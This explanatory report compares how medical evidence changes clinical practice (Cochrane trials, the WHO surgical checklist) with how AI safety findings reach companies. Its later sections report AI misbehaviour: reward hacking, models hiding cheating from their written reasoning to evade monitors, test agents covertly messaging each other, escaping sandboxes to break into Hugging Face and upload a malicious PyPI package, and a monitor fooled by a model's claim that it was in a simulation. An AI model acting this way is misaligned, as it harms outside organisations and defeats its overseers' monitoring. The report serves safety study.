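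The researchers tested GUIDE on 12 questions from NICE's eye-care guidelines and compared its output with NICE's. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of expert time. They then repeated the test with a single language model, GPT-4.1, and no experts or checking agents.

| Measure | GUIDE with experts | One model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies included (recall) | 89% | 80% |
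| Included studies that were relevant (precision) | 85% | 66% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98% | 85% |
| Same certainty rating as NICE | 86% | 69% |
| Recommendation exactly consistent with NICE's | 83% | 50% |

The single model had difficulty detecting missing information. For example, when a trial report mentioned sealed envelopes, the model treated this as evidence that the researchers had properly concealed which treatment came next, while experts saw that the report left out essential details. The test removed the experts and the checking agents together, so it can't show how much each contributed. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a current model working alone would probably do better.

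Models can more easily match published guidelines that were in their training data. Lin and colleagues therefore tested GUIDE on six questions from guidelines published after the models' training data ended. On all six, its recommendations were in the same direction as NICE's.

They also ran a live update of NICE's 2017 advice against offering cataract patients multifocal lenses, which are meant to give both near and distance vision. One group of specialists used GUIDE and another worked without it. Both groups concluded that doctors should now consider the lenses. A panel of 15 eye specialists, who didn't know which version was which, gave the two new recommendations similar scores (3.73 and 3.87 out of 5) and the old one 1.53.

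Comparing GUIDE's 192 minutes with the human group's 23 days is not quite fair. The 23 days are calendar time, and the human group spent 138 working hours on reading, extraction and grading before its eight-member committee deliberated over three days. In the GUIDE group, two specialists deliberated with AI agents that played a committee chair, two eye doctors, a patient and other members. Some of the time saved therefore came from replacing a committee, and an agent playing a patient can't show what real patients would accept. Even so, GUIDE took 65 minutes of expert time, far less than the human group's 138 hours.

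Evidence from other tools is more limited. Song and colleagues found 24 studies that used AI or partly automated tools to keep reviews up to date, and only three showed a gain in efficiency. Their search ended in April 2025, before much of the recent progress. Most tools extracted data or assessed bias, and only one helped publish the update.

Models also need to convey how strong the evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 freely available models to grade the support for clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. The models were small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, and were given only a one-sentence claim. GUIDE's agents were given the trial reports, which may explain much of the difference.

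### The nearest counterpart in AI safety

AI safety has no living guideline. The closest thing to a regularly updated review of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report includes.

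An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the team also published two shorter "Key Updates" in between. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The gap between the two full reports was about as long as the median life of NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations.

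The updates make the process faster, but it still differs from a living guideline. Each update covers a broad theme, whereas NICE could replace a single recommendation when one trial reported results. The updates also describe in prose where evidence is limited or experts disagree, rather than rating each finding on a fixed scale like GRADE's. Readers can learn that the evidence on a risk is weak, but they can't easily compare it with the evidence on another risk or see whether it has become stronger since the previous edition.

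The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps explain why so many governments support it, since they can accept a summary of the evidence without agreeing on what to do. But it leaves each company or legislature to work out for itself what the evidence requires. Because WHO and NICE had stated who should get a steroid, researchers could count how many British patients on oxygen received one. The report gives companies no such instruction, so nobody can measure how many follow it.

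## Randomised trials of ways to change professional practice

Sending doctors a guideline often changes little, even when its instructions are exact. *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* describes a Canadian trial in which the local medical governing body sent randomly chosen family doctors a one-page summary of a guideline on angina drugs. These doctors prescribed beta blockers no more often than doctors who had not received the summary.

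Health services try to change how doctors practise by holding training meetings, building reminders into computer systems and showing doctors how their work compares with that of others. Researchers have tested these strategies in hundreds of randomised trials, and Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, has pooled many of the results. The usual measure is the absolute change in compliance. If 40 percent of patients get the recommended care in clinics without reminders and 45 percent get it in clinics with them, the change is 5 percentage points.

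### Randomising hospitals instead of patients

In a drug trial, researchers usually assign each patient at random. This doesn't work well for testing a training course for doctors, because a trained doctor will also use the training on patients in the control group. Doctors also share what they learn with colleagues. Both problems make the two groups more alike, so the measured effect is smaller than the real one.

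A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole clinics, hospitals or towns. All staff at the chosen hospitals get the training, staff at the others carry on as usual, and the researchers compare the care that patients receive. If every hospital will eventually get the training, the researchers can use a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without it and switch over in random order.

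The drawback is that patients at one hospital tend to get similar care, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per cluster. The intracluster correlation (ICC) is 0 if patients in the same hospital are no more alike than patients in different hospitals, and 1 if patients in the same hospital are identical. For 20 hospitals with 100 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 patients give only as much information as about 336 patients assigned individually. Recruiting more hospitals helps much more than recruiting more patients at each one.

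Researchers who ignore clustering when they analyse a trial can mistake chance differences for real ones. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found this error in 18 of 113 clustered trials. They corrected for it by multiplying each trial's standard error by the square root of the design effect. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) found that trials with such errors tended to report larger effects.

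### Small average gains

The table shows the main Cochrane results, with the 2012 edition of the feedback review beside its 2025 update. The last column gives the range containing the middle half of the results.

| Strategy | Year of review | Studies included | Median change in compliance (points) | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 2020 | 84 | +4 | 1 to 9 |
| Educational meetings | 2021 | 215 | +4.0 | 0.3 to 13 |
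| Reminders on screen | 2009 | 28 | +4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| Computer-generated reminders on paper | 2017 | 35 | +6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 |
| Audit and feedback | 2012 | 140 | +4.3 | 0.5 to 16 |
| Audit and feedback | 2025 | 292 | +2.7 | 0 to 8.6 |

Distributing printed materials comes closest to simply publishing a guideline. The figure from Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* rests on randomised trials, which made up only 32 of the 84 studies. The reviewers could not tell whether the source, content or format of the materials made a difference. *‘It depends’* (2024), an overview of 86 systematic reviews, includes one that found printed materials had no effect on the knowledge or behaviour of primary care doctors.

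Educational meetings improved professional practice by a mean of 6.8 points and a median of 4. The mean was probably higher because a minority of trials reported large gains. Patients' health improved less than practice did, by a median of 0.1 points on yes-or-no measures. Cochrane's reviewers judged that more trials comparing meetings with no meetings were unlikely to change the result, and decided to stop updating that comparison.

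The literature search for Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* ended in July 2008, when fewer than 10 percent of American hospitals had electronic health records. Kwan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that review, later pooled 122 trials of on-screen prompts covering 1.2 million patients. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by a mean of 5.8 percentage points. That share was 39 percent in the typical control group, so a gain of this size would bring it to about 45 percent, still less than half.

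The table can't be used to rank the strategies, because each review covers different practices and different doctors. Paper reminders look best in it, but half of the studies in Cochrane's *The effect of automatically generated reminders delivered to providers on paper* concerned preventive care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, where a doctor may simply have forgotten. Paper reminders used alone raised compliance by a median of 11 points, and adding them to another strategy raised it by 4. A hospital that combines strategies therefore shouldn't expect the combined effect to equal the sum of the separate effects.

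### When the gains were larger

Audit and feedback means measuring how often a doctor follows a recommendation and then showing the doctor the result. One reason to expect this to work is that health professionals tend to overestimate their own performance, by around 20 to 30 percent according to a study cited in *Knowledge translation of research findings*.

The median effect of feedback has shrunk as trials have accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* gives a median of 7 points for the 2003 edition of the Cochrane review. The median was 4.3 points in the 2012 edition and 2.7 in the 2025 edition. Later trials may have targeted practices with less room for improvement, and the reviewers extracted the data afresh for the latest edition, so feedback may not have become less effective. The 2025 edition also reports a mean effect of 6.2 points, which gives more weight to larger trials.

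The averages conceal wide variation. In the 2012 edition, as *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* points out, a quarter of the interventions had no effect or made practice worse. Managers therefore want to know which features help. According to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, the 2012 edition found larger effects when:

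- compliance was low to begin with
- a supervisor or colleague delivered the feedback
- doctors received it more than once, and both in writing and in conversation
- it came with explicit targets and an action plan.

The 2025 update of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* supports most of this advice but contradicts the part about repetition, because trials that repeated the feedback had smaller effects. Effects were larger when the data described an individual's own practice instead of a team's, and when doctors saw how they compared with top performers or a benchmark. Comparing them with the average of all their peers made no clear difference.

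Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, and the trials differed in many ways besides the feature being studied. For instance, researchers may have repeated the feedback where they expected doctors to resist. The evidence for peer comparison is stronger, because some trials randomly assigned doctors to receive feedback with or without it.

Kwan and colleagues also could not explain why some on-screen prompts worked much better than others. Systems that required doctors to give a reason for ignoring the advice had effects 4.8 points larger than other systems (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 9.6). Letting doctors carry out the advice from within the prompt was associated with a further 4.4 points. Neither feature remained in the final model. The two characteristics that did, treating children and low initial compliance, explained almost none of the variation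 between trials. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, but researchers do not yet know how to achieve such gains reliably.

Feedback, meetings and on-screen prompts all tend to produce larger gains where initial compliance is low. This is partly because a clinic that already follows a recommendation for 95 percent of patients can gain at most 5 percentage points.

Results may also disappoint because staff hardly used the system. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems*, write that low use might explain why such systems often fail, but that researchers had not studied it systematically. Unless a trial measures fidelity, which is how closely people carry out a practice as intended once they have adopted it, researchers can't tell whether the tool didn't work or staff didn't use it.

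### The surgical safety checklist

This problem is central to a long dispute over WHO's surgical safety checklist. The checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check the patient's identity and allergies, introduce themselves, confirm that antibiotics have been given in time, and count the sponges and needles.

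In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared patients before and after its introduction and found that deaths and complications fell sharply. Within weeks of publication, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme to introduce the checklist. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

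From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used health records to compare three months of operations before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterward. They found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

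| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 patients | 109,341 / 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the Ontario result runs from 20 percent lower odds of death to 3 percent higher. The checklist may therefore have a worthwhile benefit, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly half.

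### Poor use or a weak study

The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* summarises an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who thought the likely reason was that Ontario's surgical teams hadn't really used the checklist. The hospitals themselves had reported using it in 92 percent of operations at first and in at least 98 percent later. But observers in Britain had found 55 percent compliance with the checks before surgery and 9 percent with those afterward, and a Dutch hospital had completed the whole checklist in only 39 percent of operations.

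In the Dutch data, patients whose teams completed the checklist had 77 percent lower odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced, while those whose teams completed only part of it had no reduction. This difference may overstate how much full completion matters, because a team is more likely to skip the list when a patient arrives bleeding heavily, and such patients die more often whatever the team does. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the difference.

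They also argued that the original study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not an observer was in the operating room. That makes it less likely that the observer caused the gains, but staff in unobserved rooms still knew about the study.

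Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff performed six of the basic safety steps, and those records don't settle the matter either. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. But the hospitals that improved most on this measure weren't consistently the ones where complications fell most:

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps | Complications |
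|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| Site 8 | 0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

At Site 5, staff never completed all six steps, but the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Better-timed antibiotics are a plausible explanation for that improvement. The improvement at Site 1 is harder to explain, because staff there were already doing nearly all six steps. The new team briefings, which nobody measured, may have helped, or the improvement may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

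*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a debate between Urbach and Justin Dimick on one side and Haynes and Atul Gawande on the other. Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study looked only at the first few months and included many minor operations, such as eye surgery, in which hardly anyone dies. Neither objection is very strong. The eight-hospital study began collecting its results in the first week of checklist use, so if three months is too soon to see an effect, something else must explain the gains it found. Even among Ontario patients admitted to hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative drop of about 8 percent.

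Better evidence for the surgical checklist comes from places that gave hospitals more support. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39 percent during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such change among patients who didn't have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but did not fall in other hospitals. However, hospitals chose whether to join and finish the programme, and Urbach and Dimick pointed out that deaths across the state did not fall. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from that of the training around it.

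*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers two randomised trials, but both are too weak to settle the argument. In India, researchers assigned 700 patients in a single hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths fell, but the surgical teams knew which patients were in each group and could have carried habits from one group to the other. In Norway, researchers used a stepped-wedge design, introducing the checklist in random order across five surgical specialties in two hospitals. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. The researchers then excluded the 25.6 percent of operations in the checklist group where staff had not complied, which undoes part of the randomisation because those patients may have been at greatest risk.

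Haynes and colleagues decided against randomising because staff in different operating rooms of one hospital would have influenced each other. Randomising whole hospitals would have avoided this problem. Their eight hospitals were too few for that, but Ontario had more than 100. The province could have chosen half of them at random to start using the surgical checklist a year early, given some of those hospitals team training, and sent observers to a sample of operations.

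Without such a trial, the large fall in deaths in the first study probably overstates the checklist's benefit, though there may be a smaller one. Poor use of the checklist may well explain part of the Ontario result, but nobody independently measured how teams there used it, so its defenders can't show that better use would have saved lives.

### What AI companies could borrow

All of these trials took place in health care, so applying their results to AI companies is reasoning by analogy. The mechanisms seem more likely to transfer than the effect sizes.

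The most promising approach is to build a rule into the tools that staff already use. A company's release software could block a model's deployment until a required safety test has run or a named employee has recorded a reason for skipping it. It could also start the test automatically, much as the better hospital systems let doctors order a drug from within an on-screen prompt. This might work better than in medicine, because an AI company can send every model through one release process, while a hospital can rarely block a doctor's decision. However, whoever controls the software can also switch the rule off.

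A company could give its teams peer feedback by showing each one how often it completes its safety tests on time compared with the best team. Peer feedback between companies is harder because rivals would have to publish comparable figures. Comparing companies with the best performer may work better than comparing them with the average, since comparison with the average made no clear difference in the feedback trials.

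The evidence for naming one person responsible for each practice is more indirect. Feedback worked better with a local champion the doctors already knew, and each of the eight checklist hospitals had a local project leader. But neither study randomly assigned hospitals to have such a person.

Companies also need better evidence than their own reports that staff are following a practice as intended. This is easier to check than in surgery because computer logs can record whether a test ran, which model it ran on and whether anyone stopped it early. But logs can't show whether staff took the result seriously. Haynes and Gawande describe how England's early mandate for the surgical checklist, which came with little practical support, led to very high rates of completed paperwork but only patchy meaningful use.

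The size of the effects in medicine is a poor guide to what would happen in an AI company. Doctors make the same decision hundreds of times, so a gain of 5 points across thousands of patients is worth having. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and its main concern is to avoid missing a dangerous one. The trials also tested recommendations that health services already accepted, whereas AI researchers may still disagree about whether a particular test measures the risk.

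There are also too few frontier developers for an ordinary cluster trial that randomises whole companies. One company could randomise its teams instead, but it would still struggle to detect a typical effect. Suppose teams follow a safety procedure in 40 percent of cases, a new reminder raises this to 46 percent, and the ICC is 0.1. With 20 cases per team, the design effect is 2.9, and a trial would need about 310 teams to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. A trial with 30 teams could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more, however many cases each team handled.

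Businesses that use AI are better suited to such trials because there are many thousands of them. A software supplier could randomly choose half of its business customers to receive AI agents whose access is restricted by default, and give the other half only written advice to restrict access. After six months, it could compare how many agents in each group had more access than their tasks needed.

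## Dated case histories of AI safety findings entering company practice

Without trials of that kind, the evidence on how safety findings reach AI companies comes from dated documents, such as research papers, safety frameworks, and system cards (the reports companies publish with new models to describe how they tested them). For each finding, these documents can provide up to four dates: the first public result, the first documented use by a company, the first appearance in a safety framework, and the first appearance in a code of practice or law.

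Each lag here is the number of calendar months from the first public result to the first documented use, so a finding published in June and used in September has a lag of three months. Companies often start using a method before they mention it, so use may have begun earlier than the documented date.

### Learning from human preferences

The oldest case is a training method that became standard for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that the program predicted the person would prefer.

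The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

In January 2022, 55 months after the paper, OpenAI made language models trained partly with this method the default for software developers using its service. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public that November, 65 months after the paper. Part of the delay was spent on research to adapt the method from games to text, and OpenAI researchers first tried it on language models in 2019. First use came sooner than 55 months, since OpenAI said in 2022 that customers had already been testing the new models for more than a year.

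The company had a commercial reason to adopt the method. Its human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The case is therefore a poor guide to how companies treat safety findings that only cost them money.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Developers would then use the results in decisions about training, release and security. The paper reports no experiment. Its authors included staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who were in a position to act on it.

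Some of this testing was first documented two months before the paper. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described how outside testers had checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the independent testing group METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. The first company policy appeared that September, four months after the May 2023 paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

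The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they set and assess such thresholds. The code and the law came 26 and 28 months after the paper.

The California law, SB 53, lets companies decide much of what their safety plans contain. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model without extra measures that the company's own framework required. Part of the dispute was whether the model was autonomous enough for those measures to apply. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53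 sets is". He reads the law as letting a company adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

Companies also adopted different evaluations at different times. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's cybersecurity evaluations date to February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 hacking exercises. That was 21 months after Shevlane and colleagues named cyberattacks as a capability to test for. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate assessments for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing for the first three.

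### Classifiers and inoculation prompting

Companies can use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to check what users type and what the model answers, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. Developers had screened text this way for years, but in January 2025 Anthropic published evidence that classifiers could also stop most attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. In automated tests, classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and the system refused only slightly more harmless requests.

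Four months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind. The EU code, published in July, lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. By August 2026, Anthropic's generally released models came with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

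Inoculation prompting entered company practice even faster. During training, a model may pick up a bad habit along with a useful skill. To counter this, trainers add an instruction telling the model to show the bad habit, then remove the instruction once training is over. The idea is that the model will connect the habit with the instruction and behave normally without it.

Two teams published the method in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One team worked with models trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, but a model told during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant showed no such malice afterwards under ordinary instructions.

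The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) paper includes a small test with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. The training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. Models asked to be brief during training kept almost all of the playfulness but showed almost none of the brevity once the request was removed.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. The model learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and it then did worse on every test of misalignment, including tests unrelated to coding. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated nearly all the time. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

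The documented lag is one month, from October to November, but Anthropic may not have gone from reading the papers to changing its training in that time. Its researchers had worked on the method themselves, so the company did not have to learn of the finding from the papers.

The speed also left little time to study side effects. The bad habit seems to remain in the model. In the experiments on insecure code, telling the model that it was evil brought the malicious behaviour back, and even the instruction "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. A company that tested only the model's ordinary behaviour would overestimate how well the method had worked.

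### Not penalising a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, so a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating or more serious misbehavior. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of certain cheats on coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions and answers caught 60 percent.

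The researchers then tried penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They recommended that developers avoid such pressure, even though it appears to work at first.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues took up the recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several independent groups, asked developers to consider how each training decision would affect their ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

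OpenAI had publicly adopted a version of the rule six months before it published the experiment, which is the best public evidence for the rule. When it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it explained that it could not train the hidden reasoning to comply with its policies, because the reasoning had to stay unaltered for monitoring to be useful.

Both Google and Anthropic have since broken the rule by accident. In Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

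| Measure | Change during the training run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google's run was small and not part of any product, and comparing two runs gives weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But the result matches OpenAI's result from 19 months earlier.

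Anthropic found in spring 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had mistakenly used the chain of thought, and traced the problem to several errors in the software that sets up training tasks. In April it stopped all changes to those tasks for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, added technical barriers against the same mistake, and required every repaired task to pass a new review. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to not working at all.

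These failures of fidelity differ somewhat from those seen in hospitals. A surgical team may skip a checklist because it is busy or doubts that the checklist helps. At Google and Anthropic, the staff who made the rule agreed with it, and a technical error broke it without their knowledge. A software barrier might have helped, but another message about the rule's importance would not have. People can still get around such barriers. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

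The rule may also become less useful, because even a model that nobody has penalised does not always write down what influenced it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as a core part of the company's safety cases, its written arguments that a system is safe enough. The researchers measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models were better at reasoning without writing, and further training could increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers expect more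 capable models to be harder to monitor.

Google DeepMind is already preparing in case reading a model's reasoning stops working, according to its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. It expects to rely next on AI control, which means restricting and watching a system that may not be trustworthy.

### The intervals in months

Each number in brackets is the lag in months from the first public result. A minus sign means the step came before the result, and a dash means the step has no established date.

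| Finding | First public result | First documented company use | First safety framework | First code or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 (55); ChatGPT, November 2022 (65) | — | — |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | May 2023 | March 2023 (−2) | September 2023 (4) | EU code, July 2025 (26); SB 53, September 2025 (28) |
| Classifiers for inputs and outputs | January 2025 | May 2025 (4) | — | EU code, July 2025 (6) |
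| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025 (1) | — | — |
| Not penalising written reasoning | March 2025 | September 2024 (−6) | — | — |

Of the four findings published since 2023, each was either already in use at an AI company when it was published or first adopted by one within four months. These times are not comparable with medicine's 15 to 17 years, which measure how long it takes for half of eligible patients to receive a practice. First use by one AI company is more like the first hospital trying a treatment. For inoculation prompting, the only recorded use is at Anthropic.

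The two negative numbers show a problem with counting from publication. A company that discovers something, uses it and publishes it a year later will seem to have adopted it instantly, even though its competitors had to wait the whole year. For the competitors, publication is the right starting point, and the useful endpoint is the date a second and a third company began using the method. Companies rarely publish those dates.

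These case histories leave out findings that nobody took up, as did the medical studies that started from successful practices and worked backward, so adoption looks faster and more certain than it is. A researcher could instead follow every safety paper from, say, 2023 forward, as Hecht and colleagues did with medical trials.

Researchers can't reliably measure what share of AI safety findings companies adopt. A medical guideline lists the trials it relied on, so a researcher can usually tell whether a panel used a trial. AI companies may use a safety paper's findings without ever mentioning the paper. If ten companies use a method and only four say so, the public record shows an adoption rate of at most 40 percent among them, and researchers can't tell whether the other six rejected the method, never heard of it or use it without saying so.

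Disclosure is mostly voluntary, so the record is also biased towards companies that publish a lot. Anthropic provided the first documented use in two of the five cases and much of the detail in a third, which may reflect how often it publishes as much as how quickly it adopts findings. Even the frameworks that California requires usually omit details such as the choice of training instructions.

### Lessons from the 2026 test incidents

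Companies changed their procedures much more visibly in the summer of 2026, after their own models broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. The tests were dangerous-capability evaluations of the kind Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. To test how well a model can hack, testers give it a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The exercise runs in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be cut off from the outside world, and the model runs without some of its usual safeguards.

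At OpenAI, agents meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They used the store to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in search of answers to their exercises. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems.

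OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that includes a know-do gap inside a single company:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | The security team responds to an outage that the agents caused, without its leaders knowing the significance of the messages |
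| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

About eight weeks passed between the first internal observation and the decision to stop. One team had the information, but another team that could have acted on it did not understand what it meant. No journal, panel or regulator was involved in the delay.

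News then spread between companies faster than any research finding in the table had. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. An outside partner had built the exercises and, through a misunderstanding, left them connected to the internet.

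In the most serious case, according to Anthropic's later assessment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. None of the organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusions.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the January incident might have gone undetected for much longer than seven months.

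By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed cyber evaluations under new procedures, and it required outside partners to commit to most of them.

| What had gone wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| The sandbox had an open connection to the internet | Testers check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no outside connection except to the model itself |
| Instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but not where it was allowed to look | Every instruction states the permitted targets and actions, and forbids the rest |
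| Staff usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests | A monitor watches each run, stops it if the model leaves the permitted area, and alerts a person |
| Models that could not finish an exercise looked for other ways to win | Testers first confirm that the exercise has a solution |

OpenAI drew similar lessons and announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring chains of thought. Its investigation also gives the best evidence for checking that exercises have a solution. Of the 898 tasks that its agents were attempting, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face.

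Few of these precautions were new. Security engineers have long known to check whether an isolated machine is actually isolated, and Anthropic acknowledged that such checks could have exposed the problem sooner. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it, but the effort had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran. The incidents gave companies a reason to apply known precautions to evaluations, which they had considered low-risk.

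Rules written after an accident can fit that accident too closely. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of the three main incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the company had designed them with those incidents in mind. Another set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor, like the model, accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

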